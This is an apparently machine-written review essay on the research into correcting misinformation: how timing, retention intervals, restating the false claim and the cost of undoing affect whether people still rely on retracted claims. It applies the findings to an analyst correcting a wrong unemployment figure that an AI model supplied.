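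The results on credibility only partly fit this argument. Participants gave more weight to a reliable reporter when they knew about the reporters' reliability beforehand, which is rational. But a rational reader would also use this information when it came afterwards, and participants didn't. They may have forgotten it by the final test, although Hey and colleagues think this is unlikely.

### Repairs that follow from the explanations

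If people keep a false claim because its removal leaves a gap, a correction should supply another explanation. Reviews of this research generally find that alternatives help, though often without removing the claim's influence entirely. In the online replication of the warehouse fire experiment, people who read about the arson as well as the correction didn't refer to the paint and gas cylinders significantly less than those who read only the correction. The two groups had 25 and 21 people, too few to tell whether the arson explanation had no benefit or a substantial one.

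Reminding people of the original claim should help them connect it with the correction. In the experiment by Wong and colleagues, 53% of answers mentioned the change of cause when the correction included a reminder, compared with 32% when it didn't. The correction reduced reliance on the claim by 0.21 points with the reminder and 0.15 without it. But the version with the reminder also included an explicit denial of the first explanation, while the other only gave a new one, so some of the benefit may have come from the denial.

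Either way, the result favours wording the analyst's warning so that it states the conflict with the earlier figure, as in "I said 6.4%, but that figure is out of date. The current rate is 4.6%." If the warning says only "The unemployment rate is 4.6%", the user has to notice the conflict without help.

Explaining why an error occurred seems to add little to a correction. Connor Desai and Reimers compared a plain correction with corrections that attributed the false claim to an honest mistake or to a lie. Neither explanation reduced references to the claim more than the plain correction did, in either the warehouse fire or the van crash scenario. The first experiment's estimate for the honest mistake was compatible with anything from 44% fewer references to 32% more, so a moderate benefit remains possible. But if people kept relying on retracted claims mainly because they disbelieved unexplained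 retractions, the explanations should have had a clearer effect.

These explanations described where the claim came from but gave no evidence that it was false. The researchers suggest that physical evidence against a claim might persuade people more than a story about someone's mistake. If so, an assistant could correct an error more effectively by linking to the current official figure than by apologising for using an old source. Naming the old source may still help the user guess which other figures are out of date.

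In *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024), pointing out a source's conflict of interest or poor record also reduced people's reliance on what it had said. Correcting the claim itself worked better, and doing both worked best. A checker could similarly tell users that the assistant often gets recent statistics wrong, but they might then also distrust its correct answers.

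### False claims from an AI system

In the closest test with AI-written material, Spearing and colleagues had US adults read a misleading article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. ChatGPT wrote most of the article, and the researchers edited it. The byline named either ChatGPT or a human author, Alex Kennedy. Participants then did a one-minute word puzzle and rated their agreement with seven statements, such as that lower taxes for companies and high earners would ultimately benefit all of society. A control group read nothing in favour of the theory.

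The article influenced people about equally whichever byline it had. In the first experiment, with 603 people, some of those who saw ChatGPT's byline also read the notice that ChatGPT displays: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The notice had no significant effect. A longer passage before the article, which explained how AI systems pick up biases and invent facts, lowered people's trust in AI in general but not their reliance on this article.

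The second experiment, with 620 people, used an article that cited invented experts and statistics, and it added a specific correction. After the article, some participants read a 77-word statement saying that fact-checkers had found the article's arguments misleading and its evidence largely incorrect, along with some criticisms of the theory. Because the groups were about equal in size, the reported test results also show roughly what share of the article's influence each measure undid.

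| What participants read in addition to the article | Share of its influence undone | Was the reduction significant? | Was the remaining influence significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning about AI before the article | 30% | No | Yes |
| A correction after the article | 43% | Yes | Yes |
| Both | 76% | Yes | No |

The correction reduced the article's influence, but more than half of it remained. The correction's effect (*d* = 0.36) was less than half of Walter and Murphy's average. Spearing and colleagues suggest that it was smaller because the correction didn't address each misleading argument. Even together, the two measures may not have removed all of the article's influence. The estimate leaves about a quarter of it, which the experiment may have been too small to detect.

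The experiment shows that people don't automatically discard what they read from an AI system when they learn it was wrong. It is weaker evidence of how much influence an assistant's retracted answers keep, because participants hadn't asked ChatGPT anything and the correction came from unnamed fact-checkers, not from the assistant. A correction can also supply the right answer to a factual question, such as what the unemployment rate is, but opinions about tax policy rest on more than one article, so someone could accept that the article's statistics were false and still reasonably agree with its conclusion.

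Sen and Lee had their chatbot, Drew, make its false claim in conversation, but they measured whether participants still believed the claim, not whether participants used it to answer other questions. In a test closer to the analyst's problem, an assistant would give a wrong answer, let participants work with it, and then retract it. Participants would then answer questions that depend on the retracted answer but don't mention it. A comparison group would never see the wrong answer.

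Research on biased AI advice suggests that an assistant's errors can persist even when users don't remember them as claims. In experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people classified images in a simulated medical diagnosis with help from a biased AI system, then reproduced its errors when they worked alone. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), a general warning that the AI could make mistakes reduced this carry-over in one experiment, but it didn't stop people from following the wrong advice while they had it. Neither paper tested retractions, but a user who has learned a faulty rule from many answers may need more than a correction to one of them.

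Continued influence is probably weakest for answers that users look up and don't build on, such as a train time, because the correct answer fully replaces the wrong one. It is likely stronger when the answer explains something, such as why a program crashes or why sales fell, since the user may already have drawn other conclusions from it. In the credibility results, participants who didn't yet know how reliable the first reporter was gave his claim as much weight as those who knew he was a reliable journalist. If users treat an assistant's answers the same way, a later note that an answer relied on a poor source may do little to change the explanation they have built on it.

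## How delay and distance from the original claim change a correction's effect

Suppose the analyst reads the wrong unemployment rate on a Monday, reads the correction two minutes later, and has to tell a colleague the rate from memory three weeks after that. The two minutes are the delay. Memory researchers call the three weeks between reading the correction and having to recall the rate the retention interval. A faster checker shortens the delay but not the retention interval.

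Experiments can easily confound the two, because changing the delay always changes something else. The table shows three groups who read a claim on day 0.

| Day of the correction | Day of the test | Age of the claim at the test | Age of the correction at the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 days | 7 days |
| 2 | 7 | 7 days | 5 days |
| 2 | 9 | 9 days | 7 days |

The middle group might do better than the top group only because its correction is more recent. The bottom group's correction is as old as the top group's, but its claim is older, so people may have forgotten more of it. To account for this, researchers can also test, on the same days, people who read the claim but never saw a correction. Few of the studies below did so.

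### Seconds before or after the claim

*Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) was the first study to directly compare equivalent corrections shown before, during and after a claim. In two experiments, 2,683 people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines from social media on a scale from 1 to 4. A control group saw only the headlines. Each of the other groups also saw a "true" or "false" tag, either just before each headline, alongside it, or just after rating it. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

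| When the tag appeared | Misclassified headlines a week later, compared with no tags |
|---|---|
| After the headline | 25.3% fewer |
| Alongside the headline | 8.6% fewer |
| Before the headline | 6.6% more in one experiment, 5.7% fewer in the other |

These figures combine true and false headlines, and the advantage of showing tags afterwards came largely from the true ones, for which they raised belief significantly more than tags shown at other times. Because "true" tags confirm a headline, only the results for false headlines measure the effect of corrections. Tags shown after false headlines lowered the average rating by 0.12 points and tags shown alongside them lowered it by 0.08, which wasn't a significant difference. The experiments therefore show that presenting a correction just after the claim does no harm, but they leave open whether it helps.

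Brashier and colleagues think the late tags worked as feedback, showing readers whether the rating they had just given a headline was right. Earlier research found that people learn especially well from feedback that surprises them, such as when a confident answer is wrong or an unsure guess is right. A reader who sees the tag first has not yet made a judgement for it to correct, and may not take in the headline at all.

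The result also bears on why people keep using retracted claims. A tag shown before the claim worked worst, but it should have worked best if people simply refused to change their minds, since they would have had no belief to change. The researchers therefore favour a version of the retrieval account, in which the correction fades from memory over time.

In the experiments, "after" meant immediately after the participant had read and rated the headline, on a separate screen within the task. The analyst's warning appears minutes later in a window the analyst may not be looking at, so the experiments can't show whether it would work as well. Unlike the participants, the analyst also hasn't rated the claim. Brashier and colleagues suggest that people who scroll through news without assessing it may form weaker first impressions, which would make feedback less effective. Someone who asks an assistant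 for a figure they don't know may be in a similar position, although pasting the figure into a report commits them to it in a different way.

*Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (Grady, Ditto and Loftus, 2021) made a similar comparison but found a different order. Participants read 15 headlines, including three that the researchers had invented. A warning that the story was false either covered the invented headline until the participant clicked, appeared in a box underneath it, or came on the next page, after the participant had rated the story. Two weeks later, 418 people completed a second survey that showed the invented headlines again without warnings.

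By then, the differences between the groups were small. On a five-point scale, people who had seen the warning first rated the invented headlines 0.29 points less accurate than people who had seen it underneath. The warning-first group's ratings didn't differ significantly from those of people who had seen it afterwards. When participants finally sorted all the headlines into true and false, they called an average of 1.36 of the three invented ones true, and the timing of the warning didn't significantly affect this number.

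People's political sympathies also began to affect their ratings again. With a warning before or below the headline, people initially rated false stories that suited their party about the same as those that didn't, but two weeks later they rated the agreeable ones half a point higher. Every group received warnings, so the experiment can't show how much effect they still had by then.

The two studies had different results for warnings shown before the claim, but in both, a warning shown just after the claim worked at least as well in the long run as one shown with it. A delay of a few seconds therefore seems harmless if the user reads the correction.

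### Delays of days

Delaying a correction by two days made little difference in two studies. Rich and Zaragoza (2020), in *Correcting Misinformation in News Stories*, corrected mistaken details either minutes after people had read them or two days later, and found no evidence that the delay mattered. A 2022 study by Miller and colleagues compared delays of ten minutes and two days and found no significant overall difference, according to Jia (2024), in *The effect of correction timing on the continued influence effect of misinformation*.

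Jia tested a longer delay. She divided 86 students into three groups, who read the first part of several short stories and then received the correction immediately, a day later or a week later. When the correction gave another explanation of the event, the one-week group used the retracted claim significantly more in their reasoning than either of the other groups. When the correction came from an authoritative source, the one-week group did worse than the one-day group but not significantly worse than the students corrected immediately.

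This is weak evidence that a week is too long. Each group had only 25 to 31 students, and the results varied with the measure. In direct ratings of belief, for example, the delay mattered only for stories that had little to do with students' lives, and only when the correction gave another explanation. Jia also had no uncorrected groups, so the comparison has the problem shown in the table above. The students who waited a week for the correction were also answering questions about an older story.

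For people's own mistakes, a delay may matter more. Stevens, Gonzalez and Sitzman (2021) reported in a conference poster, *Health Misconceptions Are More Likely to be Corrected If Refuted Immediately*, that people who had just answered a health question wrongly were more likely to get it right on a later test if the refutation came immediately. Brashier and colleagues had raised the opposite possibility, because some research on learning has found delayed feedback more effective than immediate feedback.

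Checking an AI answer takes seconds or minutes, far less than two days. On this evidence, the delay alone would hardly weaken a correction that the analyst reads. But participants in these experiments did nothing with the claim while they waited, whereas in two minutes the analyst can write a paragraph explaining the wrong figure, and in two days can defend it in a meeting. The experiments did not vary how much work people built on the error, which may matter more than the time that passed.

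### How long a correction lasts

The time between the correction and the test has a clearer effect. In Rich and Zaragoza's three experiments, belief in the misinformation rose during the two days after the correction, even though participants still remembered the correction. *You don't have to tell a story!*, a study of whether corrections work better as stories, found that corrections reduced reliance on false claims less when the test was delayed than when it was immediate. Participants' scores for remembering the reports fell from 81% to 62%.

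*Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (Chae, Groeling and Song, 2026) reports two panel experiments with 6,983 people in which fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but the effects largely faded within two weeks. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned: extend the power of a fact check with accuracy prompts*, the effects began to weaken after about five to seven days.

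If "largely faded" means that four fifths of the effect had gone after 14 days, and the effect shrank by the same proportion each day, it would have halved about every six days. A correction read on a Monday would keep about 70% of its effect on Thursday, 45% the following Monday and 3% after a month.

Other evidence suggests that some corrections last longer. Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, found that after a month people still believed corrected headlines at least 0.2 standard deviations less than uncorrected ones. However, participants were told to notice what the corrections changed and answered questions about every headline straight afterwards, which may have helped them remember.

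Forgetting is an obvious explanation for the decline. Persuasion researchers describe a "sleeper effect", in which a discredited message regains its influence as people stop connecting it with the reason to doubt it. *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues, 2023), a study of 612 people, found that the more people forgot that false statements had been corrected, the more their belief returned towards its original level. Wahlheim and colleagues found the same pattern for individual headlines. People continued to disbelieve a headline when they were still certain it had been corrected, but their belief rose again when they lost that certainty.

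Part of this link may run in the other direction. Wahlheim and colleagues asked participants how accurate a headline was before asking whether it had been corrected, so someone who had come to find the headline plausible might have inferred that it hadn't been. Forgetting also can't be the whole explanation, because Rich and Zaragoza's participants remembered the correction even as their belief in the error grew.

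Outside experiments, people may also encounter the original claim again. Scimex's *Fact-checking can immediately change false beliefs about COVID-19, but only briefly* describes US research in which fact-checks reduced false beliefs, often most among the most misinformed people, but had little detectable long-term effect. The researchers suggest that the volume of other news and misinformation may have overwhelmed the fact-checks. The analyst could have the same problem on a smaller scale if an old draft still contains the 6.4% figure.

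The effect of confirming a true claim also fades. In Wahlheim and colleagues' experiments, labels confirming true headlines strongly raised belief in them, but that belief then declined, more over a month than over a week. Swire and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*, found that confirming facts had a more lasting effect than retracting myths over one week, but not over three. They also found that more detailed explanations made changes in belief last longer, and that people over 65 were worse at sustaining disbelief in myths.

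If an analyst corrects a figure in a report the same day, it matters little that the correction later fades from memory, because the report still contains the new figure. Fading matters more when people rely on memory, such as for an explanation of why unemployment is high or a rule for using a piece of software.

A short prompt can slow the decline. Chae and colleagues later sent some participants "accuracy reminders", which asked them to keep thinking about whether the claims were accurate but didn't repeat the fact-check. According to Harvard's summary, people who received them were more likely to hold on to the correction for up to two weeks. An assistant could remind users when they need it rather than on a fixed date, since it can often tell when they return to a topic. If the analyst asks about unemployment again in three weeks, the assistant could mention that it gave a wrong figure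 last time. This would add to the number of warnings, so it would make most sense for errors with serious consequences.

### Why a distant correction should restate the claim

A correction beside the wrong answer can be as short as "out of date", because the user can see what it refers to, but a correction in an email has to remind the user of the answer. Wong and colleagues found that people relied less on a false explanation when the correction restated it (see the previous section). WPSU (2017) describes an earlier experiment in which Ecker and colleagues gave 60 students pairs of news stories and varied how the second story retracted a claim in the first. Retractions that explicitly restated the claim reduced its influence more than those that didn't.

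Researchers explain this by integration. A person who thinks of the old and new claims at the same time can notice that they conflict and store them together in memory, along with which one is right. Remembering one later brings back the other. If the correction doesn't remind the person of the old claim, the two stay separate in memory, and a question may bring back only the wrong one.

*Fake news reminders and veracity labels differentially benefit memory and belief accuracy* (Kemp, Loaiza and Wahlheim, 2022) separated the effect of restating a claim from the effect of labelling the correction. Participants read true and false headlines, then true headlines that corrected the false ones. Some corrections had no label, some were labelled as corrections, and some were labelled and followed a repeat of the false headline.

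On a later test, participants recalled the true details best after corrections that repeated the false headline, next best after those with only a label, and worst after those with neither. The label alone also reduced how often people gave the false detail as the true one, but repeating the false headline didn't reduce these mistakes significantly further.

In a second experiment, Kemp and colleagues put the label on some false headlines when they first appeared. Participants believed those headlines much less at the time, but the label did not improve their later recall of the corrections. A warning at the start may protect people from an error without helping them learn the right answer.

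Wahlheim and colleagues compared three kinds of correction over longer intervals, one week in an experiment with 351 people and one month in another with 369. Many of their headlines resembled the analyst's problem. One put the rise in petrol prices in the first half of 2018 at 25% when it was 15%. The table ranks the corrections by how much people still believed the false headline.

| What the correction showed | Equivalent for the analyst | Belief immediately | Belief after a week | Belief after a month |
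|---|---|---|---|---|
| The false claim, then the true one | "I said 6.4%, which is wrong. The rate is 4.6%." | Joint lowest | Lowest | Lowest |
| Only the false claim, marked false | "6.4% is wrong." | Joint lowest | Middle | Joint highest |
| Only the true claim, marked true | "The rate is 4.6%." | Highest | Highest | Joint highest |

An immediate test would not have shown the difference between the top two rows. People were also most likely to remember that there had been a correction when it had shown both claims. Some of the benefit may have come from reading time, because participants saw each claim for eight seconds, or 16 seconds when the correction showed both. A user can read the analyst's version in a few seconds, and nobody has tested whether the effect of such a short message lasts as long.

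Seeing an error several times before it is corrected has mixed effects. In *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure*, Kemp, Loaiza and colleagues (2024) showed younger and older adults false headlines once or three times, then corrected the headlines and tested participants one to three days later. Repetition made people more likely to notice that a later headline was a correction and to remember the true details. But if they had noticed a correction and then forgotten it, repetition made them more likely to give the false details. An analyst who has typed 6.4% into three documents may therefore notice the conflict with 4.6% sooner, but also be more likely to return to 6.4% after forgetting the correction.

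### Corrections that reach people who never saw the claim

A separate correction can also reach more people than the error did. If the analyst's company emails all its staff that the unemployment rate isn't 6.4%, most of them will see that figure for the first time. Some researchers have worried that such a correction could spread the error by making it familiar.

An experiment by Autry and Duarte gave some support to this worry. Telling people that a car was "not blue", when nobody had said it was, made them more likely to think it was blue. The effect came from a single story, and it wasn't statistically significant in a second experiment with more varied material. An odd denial may also make readers suspect there was some reason to believe the claim.

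Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in three experiments with 1,156 people, reported in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*. They chose news reports in which a denial would sound natural. In one, a football club had left its star player out of an important match. Versions of the report varied in whether they first said he had failed a drug test and whether they later denied it. Participants then answered questions such as how the club could avoid the situation in future, which gave them a chance to mention drugs.

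People who read only the denial didn't rely on the claim more than people who read neither the claim nor the denial, either immediately or after a week. In the third experiment, the researchers chose stories that would make readers doubt the denial, and the evidence was mixed. The risk that a correction makes people rely on the claim more may therefore be greater when it comes from a checker that users have learned to distrust, though even then the main danger is probably that they ignore it.

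Wahlheim and colleagues found that belief in a false headline sometimes ended up higher than it started. This happened when people didn't recognise that the headline had been corrected, and the correction had shown only the true claim or only the false one. These cases are hard to interpret, because people may be most likely to overlook corrections to headlines they find convincing. On average, every kind of correction reduced belief in the false headlines compared with no correction. Fear of a backfire is therefore a poor reason to withhold a valid correction or to leave the wrong figure out of it.

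### The missing experiment with AI answers

No published experiment appears to have varied the delay between an AI system's answer and its correction. Studies of cues about AI errors have varied other things. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), for example, compares studies that used general warnings, disclaimers, highlighted passages and descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail.

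Sen and Lee's experiment with the chatbot Drew comes closest, because it changed where the correction appeared. On a seven-point scale, belief in Drew's false statement fell by 2.79 points when Drew made the correction in the chat, by 3.00 when the expert chatbot made it, and by 2.61 when a web page did. Moving the correction out of the conversation made little difference to belief, but it also changed who made the correction. The experiment also led every participant to the page, whereas users who have to find it themselves might never read it.

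Everyone in that experiment had a similar delay, a round of small talk within a session of about 15 minutes. Sen and Lee also measured belief soon after the correction and had no uncorrected group. People who had believed the false statement more strongly changed their minds more (r = 0.50), as expected under the feedback explanation. But higher ratings also had more room to drop, so the correlation could arise without any benefit from surprise.

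A direct test could extend the previous section's proposed experiment on how much a retracted answer still influences people who have worked with it. The correction would arrive with the answer, a minute later, ten minutes later or the next day, and would appear on the answer itself, in a new chat message or in an email. Its wording and named source would stay the same. Some participants would have to open the correction, to show how delay affects memory and reasoning, while others could miss it, as real users can. Participants would then answer the same kind of indirect questions an hour or a week after the correction. Uncorrected groups tested on the same schedule would show how much of any change was ordinary forgetting. Some corrections would wrongly flag correct answers as errors.

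Such an experiment would need about 385 people at each delay, or 1,540 for the four delays, not counting the uncorrected groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in successful corrections from 50% to 40%. With 40 people in each group, as in Sen and Lee's study, it could reliably detect only differences of about 31 percentage points or more.

The most informative study would compare people who spend the delay building on the wrong answer with people who spend it on an unrelated task. If only the first group resisted later corrections, the cause would be the work they had done, not the time that had passed. A checker that took two minutes would then do little harm to someone who was still reading the answer, and much more to someone who had started writing something based on it.

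## When a changed belief becomes a changed action

An analyst could believe and remember the warning, know the right unemployment rate, and still leave the report unchanged. Replacing the figure takes seconds, but rewriting the paragraph about construction takes longer, and if the report has already gone to clients, someone has to write to them.

### Conclusions that outlast the claim

People may give up a false claim but keep what they concluded from it. *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail* (van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which participants read a news article about a fictional fraud and some then saw a correction. The first experiment, with 263 US adults, measured belief in the fraud and beliefs about the character and likely behaviour of the person involved. The second, with 429 Dutch adults, also measured overall evaluations of the person and tested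 several forms of correction. In both, belief in the fraud was easier to reverse than the beliefs people had inferred from it, whatever form the correction took.

The researchers think this happens because a correction often doesn't address these inferences. Learning that someone didn't commit a particular fraud doesn't show that they are honest. Similarly, the 6.4% figure led the analyst to think the government should spend more on job schemes, and the correction to 4.6% doesn't directly contradict that view.

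Part of the gap may come from how the beliefs were measured. Everyone in the first experiment read about the fraud, so the results can't show how far the article moved each belief. If it raised belief in the fraud by four points and belief in the person's dishonesty by two, a perfect correction would lower the first by twice as much as the second. Mickelberg and colleagues' experiments about John did include people who never read the allegation. Ratings of his likeability recovered after two of the three retractions, so the conclusions people draw from a claim don't always persist after the claim is retracted.

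Corrections can also overshoot. *As a Matter of Fact, Facts Don't Always Matter*, a 2026 dissertation, reports that correcting positive false claims about COVID-19 left people with more negative evaluations than they had before reading the claims. Negative claims still had some influence after correction. Explanatory corrections worked best, but even they did more to make claims seem false than to repair negative attitudes.

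People may also make small changes and leave the main conclusion alone. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) asked 51 peer reviewers of research papers whether they had considered revising their reviews after AI feedback, and separately whether they had done so. Their average answer to the first question was 4.59, slightly above the neutral point of 4. One reviewer reported "Some language changes, but not my decisions". Similarly, an analyst might replace the figure but keep the recommendation. More experienced reviewers edited less, perhaps because they were set in their views or their reviews needed less editing.

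### Votes and vitamin pills

The results of two sets of experiments on false public claims seem to conflict on whether corrections change behaviour. In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues tested fact-checks of Donald Trump during the 2016 US presidential campaign. In their first experiment, 4,186 people in two samples read either an unrelated article or one about Trump's claims of rising crime. Some versions of the crime article included official statistics showing a long-term fall in crime.

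In the smaller sample, Trump supporters' belief that crime had risen averaged 4.17 out of 5 when they read only his claims, and 3.31 when they also read the fact-check. When the article also quoted his campaign chairman rejecting the statistics, the average was 3.62. They considered the article less fair when it included the fact-check, but their beliefs were still more accurate. Their opinion of Trump didn't change significantly.

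The second experiment took place on the night of a televised debate. Participants read Trump's claim that jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio, and a random half then read that unemployment had fallen in both states. On a five-point scale of belief that unemployment had risen, the fact-check lowered Trump supporters' ratings by 0.54 points and Clinton supporters' by 0.34. Five days later, Trump supporters who had seen the fact-check were less likely to say he had won the debate, but the fact-check had no significant effect on how much they liked him or whether they planned to vote for him.

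Corrections affected how much people would pay for a false remedy. *Refuting Spurious COVID-19 Treatment Claims Reduces Demand and Misinformation Sharing* (MacFarlane, Tay and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of 678 US adults who read about vitamin E. All but a control group read a false claim that high doses prevent and cure COVID-19. Some then read either a cautious refutation that mainly pointed out the lack of evidence or a fuller one that exposed the false expert behind the claim and warned of side effects. Participants then bid part of an imaginary $5 for a bottle of capsules and chose how to respond to a social media post that repeated the claim.

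| What participants read | Average bid | Would like or share the post |
|---|---|---|
| General article on vitamin E and immunity | $2.08 | 50% |
| The same, with the false claim | $2.22 | 59% |
| False claim, then cautious refutation | $1.82 | 42% |
| False claim, then fuller refutation | $1.67 | 27% |

The refutations lowered bids by 18% and 25% compared with the uncorrected claim. But the claim itself didn't significantly raise bids, so the refutations can't have worked only by undoing its effect. The refutations also gave reasons not to buy vitamin E at all, such as its side effects. The general article suggested that vitamins help the immune system, which may have raised the control group's bids and hidden some of the claim's effect.

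The bids were hypothetical, and participants made them straight after reading. However, auctions with real money have produced similar results. In *Reducing demand for ineffective health remedies* (MacFarlane, Hurlstone and Ecker, 2018), a fuller explanation reduced bids by 23% compared with a control group that received a basic refutation of the benefits of multivitamins.

The two cases probably differ mainly in how much the action depends on the claim. Few people would buy vitamin E to treat COVID-19 if they didn't think it worked, but a voter may have many reasons to support a candidate and can reasonably vote the same way after learning that one of the candidate's statements was false. Trump's supporters had also already chosen a side, while the bidders could lower their offers without reversing an earlier decision. Delay can't fully explain the difference, because the first experiment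 on Trump found no change in opinion even immediately after the fact-check.

The unemployment figure in the analyst's report is like the bid, because only the assistant's answer supports it. The recommendation on job schemes is more like the vote. If the analyst has other reasons for it, keeping it after the correction isn't necessarily a mistake.

People also need an occasion to act on a correction. In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article and Future Citations*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre randomly divided 15,921 retracted papers into two groups and emailed researchers who had cited papers in one of them. Of the 15,667 researchers who answered a survey question, 81% hadn't known about the retractions. But the emails didn't significantly reduce new citations of the papers over the following year. Many recipients may never have planned to cite the retracted paper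 again, and researchers who weren't emailed could still cite it, so the result doesn't show that recipients disregarded the emails.

### The cost of undoing

Even someone who accepts that a correction may be valid can have a good reason not to act on it. Let q be the chance that the correction is valid, L the loss that undoing the error would avoid, and U the cost of undoing it. The user pays U whether or not the correction is valid, but avoids L only if it is. Acting is therefore worthwhile on average when:

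q × L > U

Suppose 32% of a checker's corrections are valid, as in the earlier example of positive predictive value, and a wrong figure in the report would do $100 of harm. Acting on a correction avoids an average loss of 0.32 × $100 = $32. Changing a draft costs $5 of the analyst's time, but once the report has been sent, issuing a new version and explaining it to clients costs $40.

| | Unsent draft | Sent report |
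|---|---|---|
| Average loss avoided | $32 | $32 |
| Cost of undoing | $5 | $40 |
| Average result of undoing | $27 gain | $8 loss |
| Undo if the chance of a valid correction is above | 5% | 40% |

The analyst should revise the draft but leave the sent report alone, even if their belief about the correction is the same in both cases. Disregarding a late correction can therefore be reasonable. A more accurate checker would change the second decision. If 83% of its corrections were valid, as in the earlier example with fewer false alarms, undoing the sent report would avoid an average loss of $83, more than twice the cost of undoing it.

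The rule assumes the analyst has to decide without finding out more. If the analyst can establish the right figure at a cost of C, and undoes the error only if the correction is valid, the average gain from checking is q × (L − U) − C. For the sent report, that is 0.32 × $60 − C, or $19.20 − C. For most people, the time needed to look up an official unemployment rate is worth far less than $19.20, so the analyst should check the figure before deciding to leave it. Ignoring the warning without checking makes more sense when checking would take a lot of time, for example if the assistant was explaining why sales fell.

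Lateness can also reduce L. If half the harm occurs before the correction arrives, undoing the error can prevent only the remaining $50, and the average loss avoided falls to $16. A late correction may therefore offer less benefit and cost more to act on.

The person who pays to undo an error may not be the one it harms. If clients bear $80 of the $100 loss, a selfish analyst will weigh only the other $20 against the $40 cost of undoing the error. The analyst would then leave the error in the sent report even if certain that the correction was valid, although undoing it would cost less than the $100 that the analyst and clients would lose between them.

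Some evidence suggests that people weigh the time and risk of fixing an AI's output. *OmniScribble* (2026) tested an AI tool for making animated sketches with eight people. They accepted most of its proposals immediately, often including imperfect ones that didn't seem worth more waiting. Five of the eight intervened at least once, and some repaired a flaw by hand because regenerating the whole sketch could have lost the good parts. However, they could see the flaws themselves, so they had less doubt about q than someone who receives a warning.

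Correcting an AI agent's past mistakes can also take more work the more active the agent has been. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform on which AI agents take part in debates on their users' behalf. If an agent misrepresents its user, updating its memory corrects future contributions, but the user has to find and revise each past one. Most users don't revise anything, though, so this growing workload can't explain why they don't make even a first correction.

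### Sunk costs and embarrassment

The rule leaves out time already spent. If the analyst has spent three hours on the paragraph about construction, keeping it because of those hours would be a sunk-cost mistake, since they are gone either way. The time needed to write a replacement belongs in U, and it will often be longer when the original took longer. This makes the mistake hard to detect, because someone who refuses to discard three hours of work may be avoiding another three. There seems to be no experiment on corrected AI answers that separates reluctance to waste past work from reluctance to do more, so the role of sunk costs here is only a plausible guess.

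There is better evidence on embarrassment, from scientists who doubt their own work. Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021), in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, surveyed 316 researchers, 44% of whom had lost confidence in at least one of their own findings. Only 17% of these cases were on the public record. The researchers who had kept their doubts private could give several reasons:

| Reason for not making the doubt public | Share who gave it | Part of the rule |
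|---|---|---|
| Not sure enough | 68% | Low q |
| The finding had attracted little attention | 46% | Low L |
| Might hurt co-authors' feelings | 33% | High U |
| No suitable place to publish it | 25% | High U |
| Unsure how best to communicate it | 25% | High U |
| Worried how others would see it | 24% | High U |

A reasonable person might give either of the two most common reasons. Embarrassment seems to matter less, although people may be reluctant to admit it. The researchers were also volunteers, recruited mainly through social media and mailing lists, so the percentages may not apply to scientists in general.

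Embarrassment is a real downside, so it is reasonable to count it in U. But people may well overestimate it, which would lead to errors. In experiments reported in *No harm in being self-corrective*, members of the public didn't trust researchers less for being self-critical about their findings, but did trust them less for presenting their findings as fixed and definite. An analyst who admits copying a figure from a chatbot might be received less well than those self-critical researchers, since clients could see the copying as careless.

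### Ratings two days later

Even without a checker, users can learn about errors by acting on an answer or comparing it with other sources. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects their opinion of the answer. Eight people installed a browser extension for two weeks and rated their conversations with AI assistants on five-point scales. When they later opened an email on a similar topic, the extension showed them the old conversation and asked them to rate it again. Of 182 recorded conversations, 71 were rated twice, an average of 44 hours apart.

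| Rating | Rose | Fell | Average change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | .045 |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above .1 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | .083 |

In interviews, participants attributed changes of opinion partly to what happened when they used an answer and partly to outside checks. One followed an AI recipe, found parts confusing and needed help from YouTube, though that conversation wasn't among those rated. An estate agent was completely confident in ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and emailed colleagues about it. One replied that the policy was no longer in force. The agent confirmed this elsewhere and lowered her rating. Another participant discussed a school project with an assistant, then read several research papers and raised their rating as a result.

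Participants also had to remember what they had asked and which parts of the answer they had used. The old conversation and their browsing history helped with this.

The numbers are weak evidence of a general decline in trust. Only one of the five tests was significant, and five independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 23% of the time even if nothing had changed. The 71 conversations also came from only eight people. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, which would be overwhelming evidence if each counted separately. The reported p of .068 suggests that the researchers sensibly compared participants rather than individual changes, which leaves at most eight data points.

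The study also had no group that rated answers again without a related email, so the passage of time or the repeated questions could have made people more critical. One participant said the surveys had made her warier of the assistant's flattery. The researchers didn't check which answers were right, so lower trust wasn't necessarily better judgement.

The study can show that some users reconsider an assistant's answers after using them, and how they come to do so, but it provides less evidence about whether they then undo anything. In daily surveys, participants continued to report acting on the assistants' recommendations, even when they felt the assistants were influencing their thinking less. The estate agent's lower rating shows that she lost trust in the answer, but not whether she wrote to her colleagues again to withdraw it.

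## Which ways of showing a check change what users do

A developer can choose how users see the result of a check, but can't make the estate agent write to her colleagues again. Each of the main designs removes some obstacles and leaves others.

| Design | Obstacle it removes | Obstacle it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the answer until the check finishes | Nobody can use the answer before the check | Everyone waits, and errors the checker missed may look verified |
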